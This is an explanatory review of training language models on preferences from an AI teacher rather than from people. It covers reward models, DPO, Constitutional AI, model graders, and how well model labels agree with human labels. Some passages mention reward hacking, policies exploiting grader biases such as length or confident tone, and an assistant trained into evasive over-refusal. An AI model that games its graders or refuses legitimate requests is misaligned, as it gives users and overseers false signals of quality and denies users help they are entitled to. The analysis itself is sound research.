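# Teacher Preferences or Human Preferences as the Training Target for Language Models

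## What does it mean for a model to learn from a teacher's preferences?

Learning from a teacher's preferences means training one language model on the judgments of another. The model being trained, called the policy, writes answers. The teacher ranks or scores them, and training makes the answers the teacher favours more likely. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging, and is usually called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Much of its appeal is its lower cost. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people.

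The teacher usually stands in for people, but the two sometimes disagree, which raises the question of whose choice training should follow. Suppose a user asks an assistant for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. One answer is "I can't answer that." The other also declines, but explains that breaking into the network would invade the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. A crowdworker told to pick the less harmful answer chooses the flat refusal, because it is unlikely to hurt anyone. A teacher told to pick what a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say chooses the explanation.

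The example is hypothetical, but the crowdworker's part in it has a precedent. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), the source of the teacher's instruction, reported that crowdworkers labelling for the AI developer Anthropic had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, which made the company's assistant evasive.

### From labels to behaviour

A chess program can learn from wins and losses, but most of what people ask of a language model comes with no such score. Sun and van der Schaar (2025) describe this formally in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*. The state is the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or part of one) to produce the next state. The reward is missing, so developers have to construct it from data. For open-ended tasks, the data are often preference labels, each recording which of two answers to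 the same prompt a labeller judged better.

In the standard sequence, as Lee and colleagues describe it, developers first fine-tune a model on example answers. The model then writes two answers to each prompt, and a labeller (originally a person) picks the better one. Many thousands of these picks make up a dataset of preferred and rejected answers.

The next step turns picks into numbers. A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score, r. To fit it, developers need an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry formula, after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry:

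P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of winning. A one-point lead gives A a 73% chance, and a two-point lead gives it 88%. Fitting the network means adjusting it to minimise the average of −log sigmoid(r(winner) − r(loser)), which yields the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Adding ten points to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

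The formula does not account for who made each choice. If 60% of the labels on a pair favour A, the best fit scores A ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, higher than B, whether every labeller leaned slightly towards A or 60% strongly preferred A and the rest strongly preferred B. The formula also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If one majority prefers A to B, another prefers B to C and a third prefers C to A, all by the same margin, the best fit gives all three answers the same score.

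Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model, writes answers to a large set of prompts and receives the reward model's score for each finished answer. Training raises the probability of answers that score better than expected. Unchecked, this can drift into text that scores highly and reads badly, so developers usually add a penalty based on KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from the model it started as. Lee and colleagues maximise the average, over prompts and sampled answers, of

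(1 − β) · r(answer) − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with β set to 0.05. The penalty restrains how far the policy travels. What counts as a better answer still comes from the labels.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the policy without a separate reward model. In the known best solution to the objective above, each answer's probability is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. The ratio of the two probabilities therefore determines the score, up to a constant that cancels when one compares two answers to the same prompt. DPO replaces r in the Bradley–Terry formula with the logarithm of that ratio, times a constant, and trains the policy directly on the labels. This makes training much simpler, but one still has to choose whose labels to use.

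### Where the teacher enters

The labeller in this sequence does not have to be human. Lee and colleagues gave a general-purpose model the instructions, the source text and two candidate answers, then measured the probabilities it assigned to the tokens "1" and "2". The resulting label is a split, such as 0.6 to 0.4, whereas a person would just choose one answer. The order of the candidates affected the labels. When the researchers swapped them, their largest labeller favoured the same position in 18% of cases and their smallest in 56%, so they ran every pair in both orders and averaged the results.

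A teacher can also score answers during training, without a reward model. In Lee and colleagues' version, the teacher rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the reward is the average of the ten possible scores, weighted by the probability the teacher gives each one. If the teacher puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8, the average is 7.5, which they then rescale to lie between −1 and 1. They use this method because a reward model learns from the starting model's answers and becomes stale once the policy writes different ones, which soon happens. A live teacher grades the policy's current answers, but this requires a call to the teacher for every sampled answer.

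Rubrics break the judgment into parts. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training agents that write research reports, a model judge scores each criterion from 0 to 4. The scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, go into a weighted mean:

R = Σ(weight × score) / Σ(weight)

A report that fully meets a criterion of weight 3 and half meets one of weight 1 gets 3.5/4, or 0.875. This score makes up half the total reward, and separate terms for format, citations and use of the search tool make up the rest. The judge in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) uses a coarser scale of yes, part or no.

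Models often write the rubrics too. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) includes a template for prompting a model to write criteria from a question and a reference answer, and to sort them into essential, important, optional and pitfall. Conciseness is listed as optional, and only "if brevity is valued". A model's preferences can therefore enter through the grading and, less visibly, through the choice and weighting of criteria.

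### Constitutional AI

Lee and colleagues credit Bai and colleagues with the first attempt at reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Two of Bai and colleagues' motives were to make the model less evasive and to make its training goals easier to understand. RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, too many for anyone to read through and summarize. Bai and colleagues wrote 16 principles about harmlessness, a list short enough for anyone to read, and called it a constitution.

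Their method has a supervised phase and a reinforcement learning phase. In the supervised phase, a model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to elicit harmful content. It then criticises its answer against a randomly drawn principle and rewrites it, repeating this several times with new principles. The researchers then fine-tune a new model on the rewritten answers.

That new model then wrote pairs of answers, and a separate feedback model chose between them, again using a principle drawn at random for each pair. This gave 182,831 labels for harmlessness. Bai and colleagues mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, fitted a single reward model to the combined data and trained the policy against it. The first well-known use of a teacher therefore relied on a model's judgments only for harmlessness, and still used human judgments for helpfulness.

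Developers can decide how much a teacher's confidence counts in training, even when the teacher chooses the preferred response. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, it became almost certain of nearly every choice, and policies trained on those labels gave extreme responses. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this limited the score difference implied by any single label to about 0.41 points.

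The final policy was reportedly almost never evasive. It is hard to say how much the teacher's labels contributed to this. The rewritten answers from the supervised phase were already rarely evasive, and the model trained on them generated the pairs of answers that the teacher compared, so the teacher probably seldom had an evasive answer to reject.

### Model graders in current practice

Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness, but some developers have since cut back on those too. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, states this most plainly. It distinguishes tasks that a program can check, such as code with test cases, from tasks that are hard to verify. Developers traditionally handled hard-to-verify tasks with a reward model fitted to extensive human annotation. DeepSeek has replaced it with a generative reward model, a language model that reasons its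 way to an evaluation, guided by rubrics. The policy itself is the grader, and it learns to judge and to answer together. DeepSeek still uses human annotation, but only a "minimal set". It presents combining the policy and the grader as a strength, because the model can use its reasoning ability when grading. The combination also means that the policy and its teacher are likely to share blind spots.

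(DeepSeek uses the word "teacher" for something else. It trains more than ten specialist models and merges them by distillation, in which one student learns to match the specialists' token probabilities. The student copies what the specialists would write, and whatever the grader taught them comes along with it.)

Moonshot AI had taken a similar route with its Kimi models. In *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), the model compares pairs of its own answers against several sets of rubrics. Core rubrics express the values Moonshot wants in its assistant, prescriptive rubrics guard against reward hacking (raising the score without doing the task well), and human annotators wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Moonshot first trained the model to judge answers using a mix of open-source and in-house preference datasets, then kept updating it during training with results from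 checkable tasks. In *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026), model graders covered coding and search agents as well as chat, and applied "Kimi's internal value criteria".

At Anthropic, the constitution has grown from 16 principles into a long document. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that it "plays a crucial role in our training process", and Azar (2026) reported in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* that its uses include generating synthetic data and ranking responses. It is less clear how much of the ranking is done by models and how much by people. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could describe labels from either.

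The documents from these three developers show that model graders are regularly used to train large commercial models, though they don't establish what OpenAI or Google does. The graders' role is limited, however. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) credits essentially all of its post-training gains to larger, more varied and more verifiable synthetic tasks and environments, and describes its optimisation procedure as unremarkable. When a program can check the result, nobody's preference needs to decide it, so the teacher's preferences matter most for everything else, including advice, explanation, prose style and tone.

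### What "human preference" can mean

Whether a teacher gets human preferences right depends on which preferences one has in mind.

On the simplest reading, a preference is the answer a person picked under particular instructions. These choices are easy to observe, and they shift with the instructions. Anthropic originally asked crowdworkers only to choose the more harmless answer. For the evaluations in *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues told workers to prefer the less evasive answer when two were equally harmless. The gap in harmlessness scores between their RLHF models with and without harmlessness training was much smaller than in their earlier work. They attributed this to the new instructions, though they had also switched from Upwork and MTurk workers to Surge AI workers.

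An aggregate is the pooled preference of a stated population, such as the users of a product, the adults of a country or a panel of doctors. Producing one requires deciding who belongs to the population and how to combine their views. Developers who fit a reward model to crowdworkers' labels make both choices by default. The population is whoever accepted the work, and the rule for combining views is Bradley–Terry, which turns a 60–40 split into a modestly higher score for the majority's answer and keeps no other information about the minority's preferences.

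A considered preference is what a person would prefer with adequate information, time and reflection. Nobody can observe it directly, but it can plainly differ from a vote. Lee and colleagues found a summary of an online post that gave the author's age as 20, which the post neither stated nor implied. A reader in a hurry might well like the extra detail, but presumably would not after checking the post. Developers can get closer to considered preferences by paying for time, sources and expertise. Lee and colleagues recommend something similar for medicine, law and employment, where they would treat the judgments of carefully trained experts as the gold standard. The "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" in Anthropic's principle is a similar standard, but it appeals to the judgment of an admirable stranger rather than to what a particular person would prefer on reflection.

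The crowdworker in the wifi example might vote for the refusal but, on reflection, prefer the explanation. The teacher's choice would then contradict the vote but match the crowdworker's considered preference. We can't tell from the label alone whether this happened.

### Predictor, delegate, authority

What a disagreement between teacher and people amounts to also depends on the job the teacher has.

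A teacher used as a predictor forecasts human votes. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) trains a model to write rubrics and rewards it when a rubric scores the report that people preferred above the one they rejected. The reward also covers format and a model judge's assessment of the rubric, but only the ranking term is based directly on human comparisons of reports. When a predictor's forecast differs from the votes, the predictor is wrong, and researchers can count these errors. They need to specify which votes they mean, because a teacher can be wrong about one crowdworker's vote and right about the majority's.

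A delegate applies principles that people wrote, as Bai and colleagues' feedback model did. In the wifi example, a delegate may be right to overrule the crowdworker, because the principle requires something the crowdworker was not considering. The fair test is whether the people who wrote the principle would accept how the teacher applied it. That is harder to determine than the number of matching votes, and the wording often leaves the teacher plenty of room for interpretation. Moonshot can make some of Kimi K2's rubrics mandatory, yet the model "retains the flexibility to weigh them against its internal priors".

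When the teacher is an authority, its preference is the standard, and no human vote or text is used to justify it. Few developers would describe their teacher this way, but some research set-ups come close. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy writes the evaluation criteria for its own further training. In *MatrixReward* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Flash writes three to five rubrics for each query, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B supplies the reward, and the smaller Qwen3-8B is the policy. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B then also judges the policy on all four benchmarks. If it gives high scores to something people dislike, the policy can learn to produce it, and the benchmarks will record an improvement.

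A teacher's role can also change during a single training run. Suppose developers have checked the teacher's rankings against human votes on answers from the starting model. As training changes the model, it produces new kinds of answers that no person has compared, but the teacher's rankings continue to guide its training. Developers can only find out whether those rankings still predict human votes by collecting new votes.

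## How closely do model labels match human labels?

The simplest way to compare two labellers is their agreement rate, the share of answer pairs on which they choose the same answer. It works for other labels too, such as whether an answer meets a criterion. Some agreement is luck, since two labellers tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

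Kappa is 0 when labellers agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they always agree. In *MKA* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, people and a judge (a model labeller used only for evaluation) each passed about 70% of the criteria they checked. Labellers passing criteria at random at those rates would agree on 57.6% of them. The people and the judge agreed on 96.2%, so kappa is (0.962 − 0.576) / (1 − 0.576), or about 0.91. For preference pairs in random order, chance agreement is about 50%, so an agreement rate of 66% gives a kappa of 0.32.

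A model's agreement with human labels is hard to interpret without knowing how often people agree with each other. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) used a judge model to classify how chatbots respond when a user disputes what they said. On one part of the classification, the judge's kappa with a human expert was 0.52, and a second expert's kappa with the first was 0.54. The judge agreed with the expert about as well as another expert did, so its low kappa reflects the difficulty of the task.

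### Agreement by field

Several recent studies report both figures. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) reanalyses experts' comparisons of conversations from MT-Bench, a 2023 chat benchmark. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six annotators checked chatbot answers for violations of a rubric. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), two reviewers checked models' software specifications against lists of criteria. In *GDPval* (2025), professionals compared work from their own occupations, spending over an hour on each comparison. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports quality and diversity labels for 100 samples.

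| Field | Labelling task | Model with people | People with each other | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Choose between two conversations | 68%* | 66% | Calderon and colleagues |
| Chat | Spot rubric violations | 86.7% | 88.9% | *EUDAIMONIA* |
| Code | Check specifications against criteria | 89.9% | 89.6% | *SLR-Eval* |
| Expert work | Choose between two pieces of work | 66% | 71% | *GDPval* |
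| Expert work | Pass or fail each criterion | 96.2% | 99.8% | *MKA* |
| Creative writing | Label quality and diversity | 89.9%* | 91.6% | *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* |

*Agreement with people's pooled label, which favours the model, as explained below.

In every row, the model's figure is within about five points of the human figure. The first row is for GPT-4o, which is now an old model. AlpacaFarm, a simulator of preference training, had already reported 65% for the model and 66% for humans in 2023. The rates depend more on the labelling task than on the field. Labellers agree on roughly 87% or more of cases when they check one criterion at a time, but on only about two thirds when they choose between whole answers, perhaps because they have to decide how much accuracy, clarity and completeness each matter. Grading by rubric avoids much of this disagreement, though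 somebody still has to choose and weight the criteria.

Agreement rates also depend on how agreement is counted. *MindTailor* (2026) reports that people agreed with each other on MT-Bench about 63% of the time when ties counted as a possible label and 81% when researchers left ties out. In medicine, *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found that agreement between model judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96% across 13 studies, with a median of 83%. In one of those studies, the judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority only 51% of the time.

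Some of the shortfall comes from model error. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) tested judges on pairs of Reddit stories. The best off-the-shelf judge matched human preferences on 73% of pairs, and reward models trained on about 44,000 human-labelled pairs reached 78%. Disagreement among people can't explain the five-point difference, because the trained models learned to predict those preferences. Agreement looks worse on other aspects of fiction. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no correlation (0.01) between model and human scores for how surprising a human-written story was. For web development, *WebDevJudge* (2025) concluded that the model judges of the time could not effectively replace people.

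### Why pooled labels favour the model

Many studies measure how often one person agrees with another, but measure the model's agreement with the majority or average of several people, which is an easier target. Suppose most people would prefer one response in each pair, and each person independently picks it 80% of the time. Two people then agree on 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²). The majority of three people picks that response about 90% of the time, so a fourth person would agree with the majority on 74% of pairs. A model exactly as good as a person would therefore score six points higher than a person.

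The effect may help explain why models sometimes agree with combined human labels more than individual people agree with each other. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), a judge matched the majority of participants on 72% of pairs of arguments, while two participants agreed with each other on 56%. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, found kappas of 0.63 and 0.65 between two models and the average of two experts, compared with 0.40 between the experts themselves on the same quality. The paper warns against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

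He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, made the comparison fairer by holding out each person in turn and comparing that person's ratings with the median of the others'. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that handles graded ratings and more than two raters. For the readability of code, the held-out people had an alpha of 0.40 with the median of the others, while the model Mistral Large had an alpha of 0.28 with the median rating. The model would appear to do better than people if its score were compared with the alpha of 0.23 among individual people.

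Newer models did not close the gap. When rating readability, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored between 0.17 and 0.19. When rating how well a commit message (a programmer's note on a code change) explained the reason for the change, they scored between 0.60 and 0.64, compared with 0.78 for held-out people. These results are less favourable to models than those in the table, and they concern graded ratings of quality, which leave more room for disagreement than pass-or-fail judgements.

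He and colleagues also tested the claim that models do better than people on disputed items. GPT-4-turbo seemed far more reliable than the raters on code summaries where the raters disagreed. The researchers then replaced the model with a held-out person and selected summaries on which the two remaining raters disagreed. For Java code, the person's apparent advantage over those raters was 0.48, and GPT-4-turbo's was 0.26 on the same summaries. Selecting items because two raters disagree makes those raters look unreliable, so almost anyone else will seem better.

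### Two labellers with the same agreement rate

Even a fair agreement rate doesn't show which pairs the model gets wrong, and for training this can matter more than how many it gets wrong. Two labellers could each agree with people on 75% of pairs but make their errors on different pairs.

The first reverses a random quarter of people's choices. This is label noise, error unrelated to the content of the answers. If a share p of people prefer answer A, and the labeller reverses a share e of choices, then the share of its labels favouring A is

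p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = p(1 − 2e) + e

With p = 0.80 and e = 0.25, this comes to 0.65. The preference looks weaker, but A is still preferred, as it would be for any e below 0.5. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, A's lead shrinks from 1.39 points to 0.62. Given enough labels, the reward model would still rank the two answers correctly.

The second labeller errs only when the worse answer is longer. If the better answer is longer in 50 of 100 pairs, the labeller gets those 50 right and 25 of the other 50 wrong. It therefore picks the longer answer in 75 pairs, whereas people picked it in 50. This is label bias, meaning error that consistently favours some property. When the better answer is shorter, the labeller chooses each answer equally often, so its labels don't train the policy to prefer quality to length. The policy learns to write long answers, and collecting more labels of this kind only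 strengthens that tendency.

*Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) reports that a model judge's score was within ten percentage points of a person's in 40% of cases, while two people's scores were that close in 46.7%. The judge was 6.4 points more lenient on average. This leniency would not affect a policy trained on comparisons if it applied equally to every answer. But if the judge gave the extra points mainly to confident answers, for example, the policy would learn to sound confident.

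### What the disagreements are about

To tell noise from bias, researchers have to look at what the preferred answers have in common. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) made an early systematic attempt in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*. They took about 5,200 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users put a question to two models and pick the better answer. They then collected choices on the same pairs from 32 models and compared the two answers in each pair on 29 properties, including friendliness, length and freedom from errors. They scored each property +1 if answer A had more of it, −1 if B did and 0 if they were equal.

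A logistic regression used these comparisons to predict each labeller's choices:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + α₂₉x₂₉)

Here x is the comparison on a property and α is the weight the labeller seems to give that property. The Bayesian regression started from the assumption that each weight was probably near zero and updated it using the data. If an answer is better on one property and equal on all the others, its chance of winning is sigmoid(α), where α is the weight of that property.

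Chatbot Arena users had a 62.9% chance of preferring an answer that avoided a severe error, compared with 76.2% for GPT-4-Turbo, then one of the most advanced models. For moderate errors, the figures were 52.5% and 58.0%, and minor errors had little effect on either's preferences. Users clearly disliked answers that admitted limits and preferred answers that supported their own views. GPT-4-Turbo put more weight on correctness, clarity and harmlessness.

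However, the comparison on errors is flawed because GPT-4-Turbo annotated nearly all the properties, including the errors. If it missed an error when choosing, it probably missed it when annotating too, which would make it look more sensitive to errors than it was. Four authors checked its annotations and agreed with 85.1% of the errors it listed. Users may also have overlooked errors they would have minded, so their preferences after checking the answers could be closer to GPT-4-Turbo's choices than their votes were.

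The form of the regression is another reason for caution. In *Learning What Evaluators Value*, Kitch and Shah (2026) proved that a linear model can rank two criteria in the wrong order of importance when people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum and some kinds of case are rarer than others in the data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method may miss interactions between properties.

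Their training experiment shows that a policy can learn a labeller's preferences. They used the fitted weights to generate preference labels and trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, on them with DPO. Training towards GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences raised the model's win rate against reference answers from 6.5% to 17.3%, as judged by GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same procedure with GPT-4-Turbo as both target and judge raised the win rate only from 3.1% to 4.1%.

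In *DSArena*, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison with current models. Users of their site submitted data and a question, then chose between two complete analyses without knowing which models had written them. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the user's vote 66% to 67% of the time. Only one user voted on each pair, so the data don't show how often two users would agree with each other.

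Users chose the report with more figures in 69.7% of pairs, while the judges did so in 56.7% on average. The judges more often favoured analyses that had made more use of tools, and their explanations stressed validation and statistical support. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one report had better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 40.5% of these pairs, and the judges chose it in 68% to 78%. The sample is small, and the judges themselves decided which report was more correct. Still, the result is similar to Li and colleagues', and in both cases it is unclear whether the model misjudged what people prefer or correctly identified the better answer.

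Model labels can differ sharply from human labels on matters of taste. Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models*, gave programmers and models nearly 3,000 pairs of code snippets that solved the same problem but differed in features such as how heavily they were commented. Most models gave more extreme ratings than the programmers did. GPT-5 mini came closest to the programmers' overall spread of ratings, but its ratings of individual pairs still differed sharply from theirs. Many models also contradicted themselves, preferring light commenting when they read a description but heavy commenting when they saw the code, or the reverse.

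### When can a model replace a human labeller?

Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test, or alt-test, reduces the comparison between model and human labels to a yes-or-no decision. It requires at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. Researchers leave out one person at a time and check, for each item, whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. Suppose three people choose A, A and B, and the model chooses A. When the third person is left out, the model matches both others and the third person matches neither, so the item counts as a success for the model only. When the first person is left out, the model and that person each match one of the remaining two, so the item counts as a success for both.

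For each person, the researchers then test whether

model's success rate > person's success rate − ε

holds by a statistically significant margin. The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of using a model. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for replacing crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs most. A model passes if it beats at least half of the people in this way.

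The study tested six models on ten datasets, with tasks ranging from restaurant reviews to images of skin lesions. At least one model passed with some form of prompting on every dataset except MT-Bench, which contains chat data. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with the majority 68% of the time, while people agreed with each other 66% of the time, but with a plain prompt it did not beat any of the three experts.

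The alt-test needs the same people to label every item, but preference datasets often spread the work over many people who each label a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *ALTRA-TEST*. Their AltRA-Test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha for the mixed panel with alpha for the human panel. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. The model passes if alpha falls by less than a set margin in at least 95% of the resamples. The default margin is a tenth of the human panel's disagreement (1 − alpha).

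On MultiPref, a set of chat preferences, the human panel's alpha was 0.28. The margin is a tenth of the gap between that and 1, or 0.072, so the mixed panel's alpha can fall to about 0.21. Swapping in Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, and swapping in GPT-5.6 Terra lowered it to 0.24.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Models passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. Results depended most on the task. Every model passed when labeling the sentiment of restaurant reviews, and none passed when labeling persuasion or loneliness. One image dataset came with known correct answers, so the researchers could check the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

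Passing the test justifies using the model in place of another person from the same pool, on similar items. The result means little if the people barely agree, and Omar and colleagues recommend an alpha of at least 0.2 among them. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that. A model can also pass while disagreeing with a minority. On a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four models passed with the whole pool, but three of them failed when the researchers ran the test on Latinx annotators alone. No test of this kind can detect errors that both the model and the people make.

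Both tests also fail to separate noise from bias, because they depend only on agreement. In the earlier example, people each pick the better answer 80% of the time and agree with each other on 68% of pairs. Suppose a model is always right when the better answer is longer, and right 70% of the time when it is shorter. If the two cases are equally common, the model is right on 85% of pairs and agrees with each person on 71%. With enough items, it would pass both tests. But it would choose the longer answer in 65% of pairs, compared with 50% for the people, and a policy trained on its labels would learn to write longer answers.

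## How do people rate models trained on each kind of label?

Agreement rates compare labels, but developers care about the trained model. A more direct test is to train one policy on human labels and another on a teacher's, then ask people which policy's answers they prefer. Such tests seem to be rare. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, still supports the claim that a teacher's labels can match human ones with experiments that Lee and colleagues first released in 2023.

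### A tie in one study and a shortfall in another

All the models in those experiments were versions of Google's PaLM 2, with the largest as the teacher and the smallest as the policy. The teacher labeled pairs of Reddit post summaries and assistant replies that people had already labeled, so the two training runs differed in little except the labels. Three raters then ranked the policies' answers to each new prompt, with no ties allowed. For harmlessness, they rated each answer separately because many answers were equally safe.

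| What people judged | Trained on human labels | Trained on teacher's labels | Starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary preferred to the starting model's | 73% | 71% | – |
| Helpful answer preferred to the starting model's | 64% | 63% | – |
| Answer rated harmless | 76% | 88% | 64% |

When raters compared the two trained policies directly, they preferred the teacher-trained one 50% of the time for summaries and 52% of the time for helpful answers. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split. Both policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model. Adjusting for length lowers their win rates against that model to 61% and 59%, but the two policies remain about equal.

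People rated the model trained on the teacher's labels clearly better on harmlessness than the one trained on human labels. A flat refusal counts as harmless, so the 88% harmlessness score doesn't measure whether the answers were useful.

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) got a less favourable result for the teacher. They first fine-tuned LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, on 10,000 example answers. Crowdworkers and simulated labellers then compared pairs of its answers to another 10,000 instructions. The simulated labellers matched people's majority choice almost as often as another person did. The researchers trained policies on each set of labels with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Crowdworkers then compared each policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of Davinci003, an OpenAI model of the time.

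| Labels used in training | Win rate against Davinci003, judged by people |
|---|---|
| Human | 55% |
| GPT-4 with a single prompt | 50% |
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Noisy simulated pool | 43% |

GPT-4's labels produced just over half the improvement that human labels did. With 805 instructions, the scores of two equally good policies would differ by five points or more about one time in twenty. The gap is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain.

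The model trained on the noisy pool's labels did much worse. The pool consisted of 13 simulated labellers, built from three OpenAI models with varied prompts, and the researchers reversed a quarter of its labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. Enough labels can outweigh such noise, but 10,000 pairs may have been too few. More worryingly, the simulated judges put the policy's win rate at 47%, up from 37% for the starting model, while people saw no improvement.

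Teacher labels may have fallen behind human labels in AlpacaFarm but tied with them in Lee and colleagues' study because of who judged the results. The models, tasks and training methods also differed, so any explanation is partly a guess. In AlpacaFarm, the training labels and the judgments of the results apparently came from the same group of 16 crowdworkers, picked for agreeing with the researchers' own choices. The policy trained on human labels was therefore trained to suit its judges. Lee and colleagues took their human labels from earlier OpenAI and Anthropic projects and recruited other people to rate the results, which would have removed most of that advantage.

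### How good does the teacher have to be?

A teacher can apparently be useful even if it predicts human choices quite poorly. Lee and colleagues repeated the summary experiment with the smallest PaLM 2 as the teacher, which was the same size as the policy. It matched human labels on only 62.7% of pairs, compared with 78.0% for the largest version. Raters still preferred the resulting policy to the starting model 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% for the policy trained with the larger teacher.

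A second experiment suggests the opposite. Changing the large teacher's prompt raised its agreement with people from 76.1% to 78.0%, and raters preferred the policy trained on the new labels in 59% of comparisons. Yet the reward model trained on those labels predicted human choices less accurately (74.2% against 77.9%). The experiment compared only two policies, so this mismatch is hard to interpret. Lee and colleagues concluded that testing a reward model properly requires training a policy with it and having people judge the answers.

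The small teacher produced a better policy when it scored answers directly during training, without a reward model. Raters preferred this policy's summaries to the starting model's 74% of the time, and to those of the policy trained through a reward model on the same teacher's labels 60% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the teacher and the starting policy were the same model. Raters preferred the trained policy to the starting one 66% of the time, which shows that training a model on its own judgments can improve how people rate it.

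In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) questioned how much of the improvement from AI feedback was due to the preference labels. Developers of open models at the time often fine-tuned on example answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained on preference labels from GPT-4, a much stronger model. The improvement might have come from learning preferences or simply from using GPT-4.

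To separate the two, the researchers trained three policies on the same prompts. One imitated GPT-3.5's answers to all of them. Another imitated GPT-3.5 on 10% of the prompts and learned from GPT-4's preference labels on the rest, using DPO. The third imitated GPT-4's answers to all of them, without preference labels. Learning from GPT-4's labels usually beat imitating GPT-3.5 by more than ten percentage points, but imitating GPT-4 did as well or better for every base model they tried. With Mistral 7B, the labels added 14.4 points and GPT-4's answers added about 20. When a policy had started by imitating GPT-4, labels from GPT-4 added little or nothing.

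Sharma and colleagues suggest this happens because preference labels only show which of the answers being compared is better, and a weak policy rarely produces a good one. They illustrated this with a toy problem that had 100 possible answers. The strong model's answers clustered around the 80th percentile for quality and the policy's around the 40th. A policy trained on error-free preference labels for its own answers still ended up worse than one that had copied the strong model.

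The model that supplied the labels, either GPT-4 or Claude, also judged these policies, and no people did. This should have helped the policies trained on labels, so the finding that imitation did about as well is more convincing, at least for that kind of pipeline.

I would not extend it to all training on a teacher's preferences, however.

Human raters found that Lee and colleagues' helpful-dialogue policy improved with a teacher no stronger than itself. Lee and colleagues' summarization results fit Sharma and colleagues' account better. The starting model had learned from summaries that Reddit users wrote for their own posts, and raters preferred the trained policies' summaries to the users' about 80% of the time. Even a small teacher's labels may have reflected a higher standard than the users' summaries met.

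In either case, a win over the starting model shows that training helped. It is only weak evidence that the teacher's preferences match people's, because almost any sensible labeller would reward answers that are better than the weak example answers.

### What happens as training continues

The win rates so far describe policies at a single, well-chosen point in training. Dubois and colleagues also tested stronger optimization, either by running PPO for longer or by generating more answers and keeping the one with the highest reward model score. For each of the three sources of labels, they plotted the policies' win rates against their reward model scores, using the same kind of labeller to supply the training labels and judge the results.

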